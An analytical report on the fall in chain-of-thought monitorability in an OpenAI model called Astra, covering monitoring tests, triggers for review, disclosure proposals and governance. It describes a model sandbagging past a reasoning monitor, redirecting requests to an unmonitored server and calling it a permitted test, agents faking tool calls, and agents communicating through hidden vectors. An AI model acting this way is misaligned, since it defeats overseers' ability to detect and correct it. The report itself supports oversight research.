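In that test, the researchers told both models to underperform, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When told to evade detection, Astra hid its underperformance far better than Sol. On a set of programming tasks, the CoT-only monitor caught none of Astra's deliberate failures under that instruction. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag in secret. This limitation also weakens other evaluations, since a low score on a dangerous capability is reassuring only if the model made an honest attempt.

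Monitors that see actions did much better against sabotage. In a simulated version of OpenAI's systems, Astra almost never evaded a monitor that was built for the test and could see everything. In one exception, it redirected requests to an unmonitored server and presented the change as a permitted test. OpenAI's production system sometimes gave the sabotage a priority too low to alert the security team immediately.

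In the most encouraging test, researchers asked Astra to secretly solve mathematics problems while it worked on a programming task. It needed 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve each problem. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that saw its reasoning and actions always detected this. OpenAI infers that evasion may be largely limited to misconduct that doesn't require written reasoning.

The test suggests that Astra can't hide long calculations in unrelated text, but it doesn't show that every complicated plan would be visible. The monitor checked for any irrelevant mathematics, which stands out in a programming task. The notes for a real act of sabotage might look like ordinary work and leave out only the harmful purpose.

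### Better behaviour or fewer detections

OpenAI justified the release by arguing that Astra is better aligned than Sol, meaning more likely to respect restrictions. Its *Safety overview* (2026) cites a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

The number of flags a model receives depends on how often it misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it. For example, if two models misbehave equally often but a monitor catches 80% of one model's misconduct and 40% of the other's, the second model will receive half as many flags. This problem affects any flag that relies on the model's reasoning.

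Apollo Research's result is less open to this objection because its testers could check the falsified labels directly. However, at the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote in 50.6% of samples that it might be in an evaluation. Apollo considers Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence, both for that reason and because it had only three days for testing.

### The 8.6-fold figure

Understanding AI, a newsletter, quotes an independent test in which Astra "has 8.6x better odds of doing a reasoning task without CoT" than Anthropic's Fable 5.1, the next best model. The article doesn't name the testers or describe the tasks, and the figure does not appear in the system card's account of monitorability. An assessor shouldn't rely on the figure until someone identifies the original test.

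Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 8.6 times the odds does not mean 8.6 times as many solved tasks.

| Fable 5.1 solves | Astra would solve |
|---|---|
| 10% | 49% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 99% |

The UK AI Security Institute's time horizons happen to give the same number, since 30.9 ÷ 3.6 is about 8.6. In the formula for time horizons, the ratio of two models' odds is

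odds ratio = (h₁ ÷ h₂)^β

where h₁ and h₂ are their horizons and β describes how steeply success falls on longer tasks. If β is 1, the odds ratio equals the ratio of the horizons. But the institute compared Astra with Sol, not Fable 5.1, so the match may be a coincidence.

The institute's result is better documented and points in the same direction. In 2025, Greenblatt measured horizons doubling every nine months. At that pace, an 8.6-fold increase would take about 28 months, but Sol and Astra came out within the same year. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the test problems in training, which would inflate its horizon. But OpenAI also found that Astra could do many more tasks with its reasoning switched off, including some that required an immediate numerical answer.

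### Why architecture cannot explain the whole decline

OpenAI says in the system card that it is "quite confident" that architectural changes were not a distinctive cause of the rise in controllability, and "fairly confident" that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it. Controllability increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models, and was correlated with the ability to work without written reasoning. The company was still investigating the cause.

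In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gives three reasons for the broader decline and does not mention architecture. He says models increasingly mix reasoning with communication that developers have to supervise, are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing because of better pretraining.

Several findings suggest that a loop cannot be the only cause. Controllability had already risen from 1.7% to 16.1% between GPT-5.5 Thinking and Sol. A model's architecture normally stays the same during reinforcement learning, so a rise during that stage must come at least partly from the training. OpenAI also changed the mix of Astra's pretraining data and how it graded the model's behaviour, so Sol and Astra differ in much more than a possible loop.

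These findings also don't rule out the architecture as a cause of the fall in monitorability. OpenAI's statement in the system card is about controllability, whereas most of the fall in monitorability came from shorter reasoning. A loop could shorten the reasoning by helping the model solve more problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI reported in November that some architectural changes improve this ability.

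The system card includes no comparison with a version of Astra that lacks the architectural changes. Without one, the evidence supports a mixture of causes but doesn't show how much each contributes.

### The dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all of whom had signed the joint paper. The three believe they lost their jobs because they had raised concerns about monitorability and pushed for industry-wide commitments to protect it. According to Understanding AI, they deny being the source for The Information.

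They also dispute the reasons they say OpenAI gave them. Korbak says the company objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation investigating the Hugging Face incident, although this was part of his job. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and denies sharing company secrets. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email, which it had given her for recruiting. She says she had asked the company to remove the access, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes.

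OpenAI says its investigation confirmed that the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken the company's trust. It denies that the decisions were about raising safety concerns. The public statements don't establish which account is correct.

### OpenAI's later steps

When OpenAI released Astra, it extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use in which the model operates tools. It also promised not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but did not specify the limit.

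In late September, OpenAI shelved the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Financial Express, OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and accurately reporting what it had done. OpenAI did not present the decision as a response to lower monitorability.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes a monitoring system with several layers. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains how the layers work. Probes on the model's internal vectors first screen its activity and pass suspicious cases to an AI reviewer, along with a random 5% of the rest. The reviewer examines the model's reasoning and use of tools. If it finds a problem, an investigative agent gathers more evidence and can run code to check what happened. Activity from major reinforcement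 learning runs and internal use of Codex goes straight to the reviewer.

The probes give OpenAI information that doesn't depend on what Astra writes. However, they only select cases for review, and the reviewer still uses the written reasoning. The review would therefore be weaker for a model that wrote less, even if the probes worked well.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo's work is the most relevant to the dispute. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six will spend four months assessing, among other claims, whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert OpenAI's safeguards. Goodfire will study the models' internal vectors. thezvi welcomes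 the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

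## Deciding when a design change needs a safety review

Astra had been in use for more than two months by the time OpenAI arranged for outside assessors to work inside the company. To judge a design earlier, a developer needs a trigger, which is a stated condition that requires it to review the design, make a disclosure or stop. For latent reasoning, the condition could be the use of a named architecture, a calculated depth above some multiple of a reference model's, a disproportionate gain in capability without chain of thought, or a measured fall in monitorability.

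### A named architecture

The simplest rule lists the designs it covers, for example "any latent recurrence". It can apply as soon as a design is proposed, and anyone with the design documents can check whether it applies. Outsiders rarely have those documents, which is why Astra's loop remains unconfirmed.

A design's name is a poor guide to how much unwritten reasoning the design allows. Under this rule, a model that runs 60 layers twice would need a review, but an ordinary model with 120 layers and about the same depth would not. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model that uses a form of DeltaNet, would probably need one too, although Sheffield and colleagues classify the increase in depth from such designs as moderate. Abstract CoT might not need one, because its invented symbols are tokens rather than vectors.

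A list of named techniques also goes out of date. Redwood Research suggests a broader condition, under which any qualitatively new technique for increasing serial depth could lead to an assessment.

### Calculated depth

A depth trigger applies when a model's opaque serial depth exceeds a set multiple of a reference model's. The developer can calculate both depths before training from the architecture, training recipe and planned deployment settings. Sheffield and colleagues say that consumer AI models can already calculate a reasonable bound when given the paper and the details of an architecture.

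Outsiders could check the figure without seeing the design. Redwood Research thinks interviews with employees might be enough, together with a way for employees to report a false figure to the outside body. According to thezvi, the assessors now working at OpenAI can use resources that include source code and technical documentation, so they may be able to check the figure more directly.

Whether a design change requires a review can depend on which earlier model the new one is compared with. Pachocki said Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been no deeper than GPT-4, or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. A rule that allowed up to twice GPT-4's depth would not have required a review of Astra, but a rule that compared Astra with its predecessor might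 have.

Comparing each model only with its predecessor can miss a large change made in small steps. If four successive models were each 1.4 times as deep as the last, none would exceed a limit of 1.5, but the fourth would be 3.8 times as deep as the model they started from. Comparing each model with a fixed reference would detect this, but it would eventually flag ordinary growth too, because depth rising by a factor of 1.22 a year passes 1.5 times the starting point in about two years. A developer could use both comparisons and publicly update the fixed reference from time to time.

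This trigger misses any loss of readable reasoning that comes from ordinary training.

### A disproportionate gain in no-CoT capability

This trigger applies when a model's ability to answer without writing out its reasoning improves much more than expected from its overall ability. Checking this requires a trained model, though a developer can estimate the effect from small prototypes. An outside tester can run the basic test if the developer provides a way to switch reasoning off, but fine-tuning the model to bring out its full ability requires more access.

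The comparison misses steady improvement and deliberate underperformance, and leaked test questions can cause a false alarm. Sheffield and colleagues point out that with new designs, testers may also not know which ways of drawing out a model's abilities are fair. With a diffusion model, for instance, they would have to decide whether a discarded draft counts as writing.

### A measured fall in monitorability

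The most direct trigger for a review is a lower score on tests of whether a monitor can detect what a model is doing. OpenAI says it has added results from its full suite of these tests to the system cards of GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5 Thinking and o3, so readers can compare those models. Outsiders can repeat only some of the tests, because others use private or restricted data, and they would also need access to the model's raw reasoning.

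This trigger misses misconduct that the suite doesn't cover or that a model avoids when it recognises a test. It can also raise a false alarm when too few real cases remain to score.

Redwood Research proposes stress tests that look for weaknesses before they appear in normal use. In one test, the model gets an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and a red team (people who try to defeat the safeguards) helps it complete the side task unnoticed. The team first tells the model to avoid a monitor that reads its chain of thought, then improves the prompt, and finally fine-tunes the model to succeed covertly. In another test, researchers take cases of misconduct that the model has committed in real use, train it to hide its intentions in some of them, and check whether it can then hide other kinds of misconduct.

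### Five cases

The table applies the triggers to five design changes to an ordinary reference model. "Latent recurrence" means that vectors from a later layer return to an earlier one. The depth limit is 1.5 times the reference model's depth. The last two columns give what the evidence so far suggests, and only tests of the actual model could settle them.

| Change | Latent recurrence | Depth above 1.5 times | Disproportionate no-CoT gain | Fall in monitorability |
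|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many layers | No | Yes, about 2 times | Possible, but overall ability should rise too | Possible |
| The same layers, looped twice | Yes | Yes, about 2 times | More likely than with added layers, judging by small models | Possible, though the two-loop Nanbeige model scored well |
| 1,000 continuous thoughts | Yes | Yes, about 1,000 times | Likely, if the model has learned to use the vectors | Likely, unless a tool can decode the vectors |
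| Diffusion with readable drafts | No if only tokens pass between drafts, yes for DiffusionGemma | No if only tokens pass; for DiffusionGemma, 1.1 or 28.6 times | Unclear, because drafts may count as writing | Not in the first tests of DiffusionGemma |
| Agents that share attention states between the same layers | No | No, barely above 1 | Not if testers examine one agent at a time | Not if testers examine one agent at a time |

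The depth trigger treats added layers and a modest loop the same way. If loops help unwritten reasoning more than added layers do, the no-CoT test should show it. A developer has to decide whether DiffusionGemma's intermediate vectors count as readable before it knows which answer would benefit it.

All four triggers can miss the last case. Suppose one agent works out something while reading a file but doesn't write it down. A second agent that receives the first agent's attention states can use the result. An overseer can read everything both agents wrote, but not the attention states passed between them. Redwood Research warns that sharing parts of the attention cache could allow worrying communication while adding little depth.

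A developer therefore needs a separate safety review trigger for any new channel through which agents exchange something other than text, and has to test the agents as a group. This trigger must also apply after training. Sheffield and colleagues expect deeply recurrent models to take a lot of research and engineering to build, but connecting them through vectors may be very easy once a developer has them.

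Astra would have met at least one of the conditions, since OpenAI reported a fall in monitorability, though only after training the model. The jump in Astra's no-CoT time horizon also looks disproportionate, but confirming this would require comparing it with the model's gain in overall capability.

### Early evidence and late evidence

Dropping a design costs least before a large training run. Afterwards, the developer has paid for the run and may have planned products around the model, so it has more reason to accept a bad result. Redwood Research makes a similar point about cost and wants reviews to cover internal prototypes as well as released models, including any general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. A prototype that capable is already expensive, so a first check should come sooner.

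Before training, however, there is no model to test. An assessor can check whether the design is on a list, but depth is the only one of the three measured quantities they can calculate. No-CoT capability becomes measurable once the model has learned something, and monitorability once it can carry out tasks. Both can change considerably during reinforcement learning, so the developer gets the most informative evidence late, when it has the least freedom to act on it.

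If the calculated depth exceeds the limit, the developer could compare small models with and without the new feature before committing to a large training run. It would repeat the tests during pretraining, before and after reinforcement learning, and whenever it raises the number of loops or lets agents communicate in a new way. A good result from the small models would justify continuing only to the next stage.

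A model should still undergo the later tests even if its depth is unchanged. Redwood Research proposes that outsiders review the evidence regularly, perhaps every six months, and possibly also whenever a new method produces a near-frontier model with significantly greater depth.

### What existing frameworks require

Frontier safety frameworks commonly tie safeguards to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds such thresholds in nine companies' policies, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A new architecture triggers these safeguards only if it makes the model capable enough to cross a threshold. A policy can contain other conditions, so anyone assessing a model from Anthropic or Google DeepMind should check the company's current policy, and Anthropic's risk reports, for terms on monitorability.

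OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a model with a High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches a Critical capability, safeguards must also cover its development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to the EU's AI Act, also uses legal thresholds for the amount of computation. These thresholds don't depend on how a model arranges that computation, so they cannot distinguish a shallow design from a deep one.

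OpenAI added requirements after its agents attacked Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. OpenAI extended this to all tool use by Astra. Automated investigators examine the model's actions and its "available reasoning". The requirement depends on capability and tool use, and a model that writes out less of its reasoning can still meet it. OpenAI also promised to revise the Preparedness Framework.

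In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive evidence-based argument like those used in other safety-critical industries, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration. In its November study, OpenAI described monitorability as a "core pillar" of its safety cases. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines tell developers to keep automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. The guidelines also call for "blocking thresholds" for models that recognise tests.

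If a rule covers every frontier run, nobody has to decide whether a design is new enough to count. But these guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, by which time the developer has usually fixed the architecture. They would still apply in time if the developer first added a loop during reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to outside users. OpenAI says it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and judges at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient. A fall in monitorability could therefore stop a model from moving to the next stage, but OpenAI could also accept the fall if it considers the other protections strong enough.

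The conditions for review in these OpenAI documents are capability, computation, tool use and stage of development. They do not include a change of architecture. The reviews tied to stage of development come closest to a trigger based on monitorability, and the first takes place when a model is ready to leave research.

### Objections to new triggers

Any fixed definition will misclassify some designs. The harmless rescaling in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, adds 12,200 steps to the model's depth. Sheffield and colleagues say a developer could justify an exception by disclosing only how much computation and how many learned parameters such steps involve. They find the design of Kimi-K3, which is harder to classify, somewhat concerning, but probably less so than an equally deep model made of ordinary layers. They add that errors of this size are small compared with the jump to continuous thought.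 That argument works well for a trigger meant to catch thousandfold increases, but less well for a limit of 1.5 or 2, where such an error could decide the result.

Replacing human judgement with a formal rule would not solve the problem. Sheffield and colleagues discuss a purely formal rule that treats any point where a model outputs only a few bits at a time as readable. This rule would count Abstract CoT as shallow, although its symbols may mean nothing to a reader. A developer could also get around the rule with one very large pass that stores thousands of results in the attention cache for later passes to read out. Preventing this would require further rules about how much computation each output may involve.

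Triggers may also delay good designs, such as a two-loop model that is cheaper to train and no harder to monitor. This is a strong argument against triggers that name specific architectures, but weaker against a depth trigger that leads only to a review. Redwood Research asks developers to publish in advance what evidence would show that a suspect design does not reduce monitorability, which would give good designs a way to pass review. Sheffield and colleagues would also exempt models that are not for general use, such as image generators and interpretability tools.

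Because a review still takes time, a developer close to the limit has an incentive to look for gains that the rule doesn't count, such as fitting more steps into each pass. This is another reason to keep the later tests even for designs below the limit.

Capability thresholds alone can't determine when a design change needs a safety review. They require safeguards for any sufficiently dangerous model, whatever its design, but they are based on the harm a model could do and don't account for how well it can be monitored. Two models that are equally good at breaking into computer systems cross the same threshold, but the one whose attempts a monitor catches less often needs stronger safeguards. Capability tests also depend on the model making an honest attempt, which OpenAI doubts it could verify for Astra.

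The objection is more convincing for a developer that already tests monitorability and acts on the result before each new stage, because a separate monitorability trigger might add little. The developer would still need some way to decide whether to begin training a design, and neither a capability threshold nor a test of the finished model can help with that decision.

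## What to disclose, and who should check it

Outsiders can rely on a trigger for safety reviews only if someone other than the developer can tell when a design meets it. On 10 September 2026, a week after OpenAI released Astra, Redwood Research published a proposal on what AI companies should disclose about architecture and monitorability, and who should verify it.

### Redwood Research's proposal

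The proposal covers every general-purpose model that is at least as capable as the best public model from six months earlier, including prototypes that never leave the company. Redwood Research includes prototypes so that public understanding of monitorability can keep up with research on new designs. Otherwise a company could work on a deeply recurrent model for a year and disclose nothing until release.

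In the first part, on architecture, companies would regularly publish externally verified information about how much latent reasoning or communication their designs allow. Redwood Research suggests reporting opaque serial depth because it reveals little else about a design. Each report would give the rough distribution of depth across the company's near-frontier models, ideally including the deepest model in more than trivial use and the models staff use most. The company would also publish its method for counting depth and apply the same method to open-weight models.

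Depth figures can leave out communication between agents, so companies should also say whether agents exchange vectors, store shared memories as vectors or receive parts of each other's attention caches. A comparison of a model's capability without chain of thought with its overall capability could supplement or replace the depth figures.

In the second part, companies would publish what they know about how monitorable their trained models are and how this varies with architecture and training. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, check that the company had described them accurately, run their own experiments and report to the public. An interval much longer than the suggested six months would be risky. In March 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor, but by September it was reporting a substantial decrease in monitorability for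 Astra.

Besides stress tests, Redwood Research proposes examining cases of real misconduct to find the largest steps of reasoning that the model never wrote down. A more laborious option is an auditing game, in which researchers train a model to misbehave in a known way and may also train it to hide this. Auditors who haven't been told about the training then use the model's written reasoning and other tools to work out how it misbehaves, what motives explain the behavior, what triggers it and what training caused it. If auditors did worse on a looped model than on a comparable ordinary one, that would be good evidence that the loop makes misconduct harder to explain.

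The third part is a published policy. It would explain which architectures the company thinks could greatly increase latent reasoning, how it would identify them, what evidence would clear a suspect design, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. The company would publish any changes to the policy. It would also disclose roughly what share of its research computing and how many researchers it devotes to such designs, which could warn outsiders before a finished model exists.

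### Checking depth without seeing the design

Redwood Research proposes letting an outside evaluator verify a model's depth by interviewing employees and taking reports of false figures, but it does not say how the interviews should work. An evaluator could show several engineers the claimed figure and the counting rules, then ask each separately how many loops the model may run and whether any late-layer vectors reach earlier layers on a later token. The public would learn only that the model is, say, 1.6 times as deep as a named open model, a ratio that many combinations of layers and loops could produce.

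This method depends on employees who know the whole design and feel safe discussing it. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers makes it harder for employees to feel safe. Two of the three say the company objected to their dealings with outside safety organisations, but OpenAI disputes this. As Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* points out, a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons not to admit it, so remaining staff can't easily tell what is safe to say.

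Under the terms of its embedded assessments, OpenAI could block publication of a depth figure that rested on interviews alone. According to thezvi, Apollo Research may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

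A better check would be for the evaluator to run the depth calculation on the model's code inside the company and take away only the result. OpenAI's embedded assessors may already be able to do this. Interviews would still help the evaluator find out whether the code matches the model the company runs, and what settings the company uses.

Evaluators also need raw reasoning from older models, or they cannot measure a decline. The OpenAI system card notes that Apollo Research could not see Sol's reasoning when it tested Astra, so it had to compare Astra with GPT-5.5 to find out whether Astra more often suspected that it was being tested. At the same reasoning setting, Astra wrote down this suspicion in 41.1% of samples and GPT-5.5 in 27.7%.

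Restrictions on an evaluator's tools can matter as much as restrictions on data. OpenAI temporarily asked the UK AI Security Institute to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. The institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare, according to Exame. The restriction also prevented the institute from using another developer's model as a monitor, which is the obvious way to check for blind spots that OpenAI's models might share.

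### An illustrative disclosure

A system card could report most of this in about a page. The entry below is for an invented model with a two-pass loop, and all its figures are invented. The monitorability scores are g-mean², which runs from 0 to 1.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Settings covered | The highest number of loops and longest input available to any user or internal team |
| Depth | 1.6 times that of Gemma 3 27B by Redwood Research's rules (previous model: 0.9 times) |
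| Routes for vectors | None from a late layer to an earlier one on a later token; agents exchange and store only text |
| No-CoT time horizon, mathematics | 9 minutes (previous model: 5) |
| No-CoT gain compared with trend | 9 index points, where the trend predicts 6 and earlier models stayed within 2 of it |
| Monitorability from reasoning alone | 0.71 (previous model: 0.78); for texts of equal length, 0.75 and 0.78 |
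| Monitorability from actions alone | 0.48 (previous model: 0.47) |
| Monitorability from both | 0.80 (previous model: 0.84) |
| CoT controllability, 750 to 1,250 tokens | 12% (previous model: 9%) |
| Known causes | Shorter reasoning explains about half of the fall; in small models trained with and without the loop, the loop lowered the score by 0.02; graders saw the reasoning in 0.3% of reinforcement learning attempts |
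| Limits of the evidence | The tests cover seven kinds of misconduct and no groups of agents; the model suspected a test in 18% of samples |
| Outside check | An evaluator ran the depth calculation on the code and repeated two of the seven tests, but did not see how much reinforcement learning the model had |

A reader could learn several things from this entry that a statement such as "monitorability has decreased slightly" would leave out. The model is about 1.8 times as deep as its predecessor, so it would exceed a limit of 1.5. Its no-CoT gain is slightly outside the usual range. The score from actions alone hardly changed, so the loss of monitorability comes from the written reasoning. A developer that relied mainly on that reasoning should therefore be more concerned than one that also monitored actions.

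The entry would not reveal the model's width or number of layers. It mentions the loop, but a developer that wanted to keep the loop secret could write "an architectural change" in the line on causes and let the evaluator confirm the comparison.

### What companies report now

OpenAI publishes much of the information on monitorability but almost none on architecture. It listed the decline among the seven most important points in its short safety overview for Astra, and the system card gives detailed results by test and by what the monitor could see. But the section on how OpenAI built the model describes only its data and reinforcement learning, in general terms, and doesn't give the model's depth or mention loops. The summary of the later OpenAI study doesn't specify the architectural changes either, so the line on known causes would be the hardest to fill in from public information.

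Outsiders also can't fill in the no-CoT line themselves. OpenAI has said it has no current plans to release the setting that switches off Astra's reasoning.

Controllability scores show why a disclosure needs fixed test conditions. OpenAI first included these scores in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). The Decoder gives that model's score for reasoning of 10,000 characters, while Financial Express gives later scores, up to Astra's 60.9%, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens. If OpenAI had also tested GPT-5.4 at the shorter length, readers could compare its score with the later ones.

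Comparing a model only with its predecessor can also make a continuing decline look modest. OpenAI says in the GPT-6.2 Astra system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. GPT-6 Astra was already much better at this than Sol, so readers need the figures for all three models.

Anthropic has published less about architecture than the proposal asks for, but it has disclosed training mistakes that may affect monitorability. It also published the experiment in which it trained a base model on paraphrases of Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning. Google DeepMind has published depth figures for its open Gemma models. Its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro describes the model as a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer. This doesn't show how deep the model is, because such a transformer can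 have any number of layers and can also loop them.

### When graders see the reasoning

A developer can also reduce monitorability by accident. If the language model that grades attempts during reinforcement learning can read the chain of thought, it may penalize mentions of misconduct and so teach the model being trained to leave them out.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 Thinking, it reaffirmed its commitment not to put direct optimisation pressure on the reasoning of its frontier models. It later built a system to scan its training runs for violations and found that graders had seen the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI disclosed this in a 2026 post, "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL", and showed a draft to outside reviewers. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during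 RL”* says that the affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts.

OpenAI argued that the exposure probably did little harm. Access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood Research mostly agreed and said the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused.

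The remaining concern is that a general score would miss rare remarks. Suppose a model mentioned a desire for power in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those. The model could learn to stop mentioning it while its reasoning otherwise stayed the same. Redwood Research puts the chance of this kind of suppression at perhaps 3% and expects that the reasoning would still reveal most attempts to do damage. But developers might lose early evidence that a model was misaligned.

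How much pressure the model received depends on how much reinforcement learning OpenAI did, which the company keeps secret. Redwood Research guessed a total of ten trillion tokens and assumed that seeing the reasoning could have changed up to 1% of the affected scores without anyone noticing. This gives

10,000,000,000,000 × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1,500,000,000

so up to 1.5 billion tokens might have received such pressure. That could be more training than in almost any published experiment on how quickly monitorability declines. OpenAI's own experiments are reassuring, since nearly all of them involved more affected samples than the released models did, but they examined other properties of the reasoning.

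Anthropic made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's chains of thought to the reward function, and that the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a smaller number of Opus 4.6's chains of thought near the end of training. Both companies deserve credit for reporting their mistakes, but the repeated errors show that a promise not to grade the reasoning is not enough without an automatic check of the training runs. Developers should therefore disclose what share of attempts they checked as well as how many violations they found.

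### Legal duties

European rules cover architecture in more detail than California's or New York's do. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the architecture and number of parameters, and to give this information to the EU's AI Office on request. The accompanying code of practice, a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance, adds a model report for the most capable models. The report should include a high-level description of the architecture, a summary of any novel architecture that materially improves capability or efficiency, and information relevant to how well safeguards work. The code gives the example of a chain of thought that is less legible to people.

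A new looped design would probably belong in such a report. But the example concerns legibility, and most of Astra's decline came from reasoning that was shorter or absent, not unreadable. A developer that interpreted the example narrowly might leave out the more important change. The report goes to the AI Office, and the code asks developers to publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

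California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises their catastrophic risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Developers don't have to describe the architecture or measure monitorability, but they must report certain critical incidents. These include cases outside testing in which a model materially increases catastrophic risk by deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

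SB 53 also protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people within the company. The law does not list private evaluators among these recipients, so an employee who told an evaluator that a depth figure was false might need separate protection. The developer could provide this in its contract with the evaluator.

### Secrecy, imitation and selective reporting

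Developers have a legitimate interest in keeping designs secret, and Redwood Research acknowledges that its proposal would require them to share some intellectual property. If a developer discloses its model's depth only as a multiple of an open model's depth, it reveals little about how to build its model. The share of research computing devoted to recurrence is more sensitive, because competitors could infer from it what a company considers promising. A company could give that figure to the evaluator, who would publish only whether the investment had grown substantially.

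A more serious objection from the standpoint of safety is that other companies might adopt a deep loop if one company confirmed that it had made its model much more capable. But secrecy can also encourage a race, as OpenAI's researchers feared after the press report on Astra's loop. A verified figure could have corrected false beliefs about the model, whereas competitors had only Pachocki's word to go on. Disclosure therefore probably reduces the pressure to imitate when the design is modest. It might increase that pressure if the loop is very deep and successful, but outsiders would also have the strongest reason to know about such a model.

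OpenAI has since published information that it considered commercially sensitive. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes Pachocki as saying that the company's internal perplexity figures give competitors a clearer picture of its position, but that the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighs this. draganover wants every frontier developer to publish how perplexity relates to no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done. A relative depth figure seems no more sensitive than this information.

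Selective reporting is a problem even when every published figure is correct. A developer can choose the tests, the length of the reasoning and the comparison model after seeing the results. In its review of the grading incident, Redwood Research considers three ways to treat evidence that a company withholds. If readers assume the withheld evidence supports the company, OpenAI's case looks very reasonable. If they ignore claims without published evidence, the case looks somewhat weaker. If they assume OpenAI chose what to publish in order to persuade them, the case is not convincing at all.

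Outside review can narrow the gap between these interpretations. Redwood Research's reviewer at first lacked information needed to judge key claims, and OpenAI added answers to the most important questions before publication. A developer could go further by committing to the tests and comparison models before training ends, publishing every result, and letting the evaluator state what was withheld and whether that could change the conclusion.

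The public has a direct interest in these checks because the failures can affect people outside the company. Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that making AI more capable must not reduce our ability to scrutinise it. They point out that independent researchers discovered an attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a software service, months after it happened. This is a good reason to give outsiders the depth figure and the monitorability results, even at some commercial cost, and to share the layer counts and training methods only with the evaluator.

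## Arguments for and against accepting less readable reasoning

People who agree on how much readability a model has lost can still disagree about whether its developer should accept the loss. In the dispute over Astra, some wanted no further loss, some would accept small changes, and others thought nobody should build a safety strategy on written reasoning. One argument for accepting the loss is that models that reason in vectors could eventually be safer than models that reason in text.

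### No further loss while safety depends on monitoring

Korbak, Balesni and Wang, the safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, took the strictest position. They sent a letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee on 8 October, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). They argued that the industry does not yet know how to develop and deploy models safely if it cannot monitor them. Understanding AI quotes their conclusion that companies relying on monitorability "should not move forward with developments that further decrease monitorability".

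In the Hugging Face attack, the agents faked some of their tool calls, the records of commands they ran. In a post quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that agents capable of long reasoning in vectors could have used this trick to construct an elaborate false account of events. Investigators would then have had neither a reliable record of actions nor readable reasoning to check it against. Alex Mallen adds that the loss of readable reasoning could be hard to reverse. If groups of agents come to depend on exchanging vectors because it is efficient, a developer would give up a lot by returning to text.

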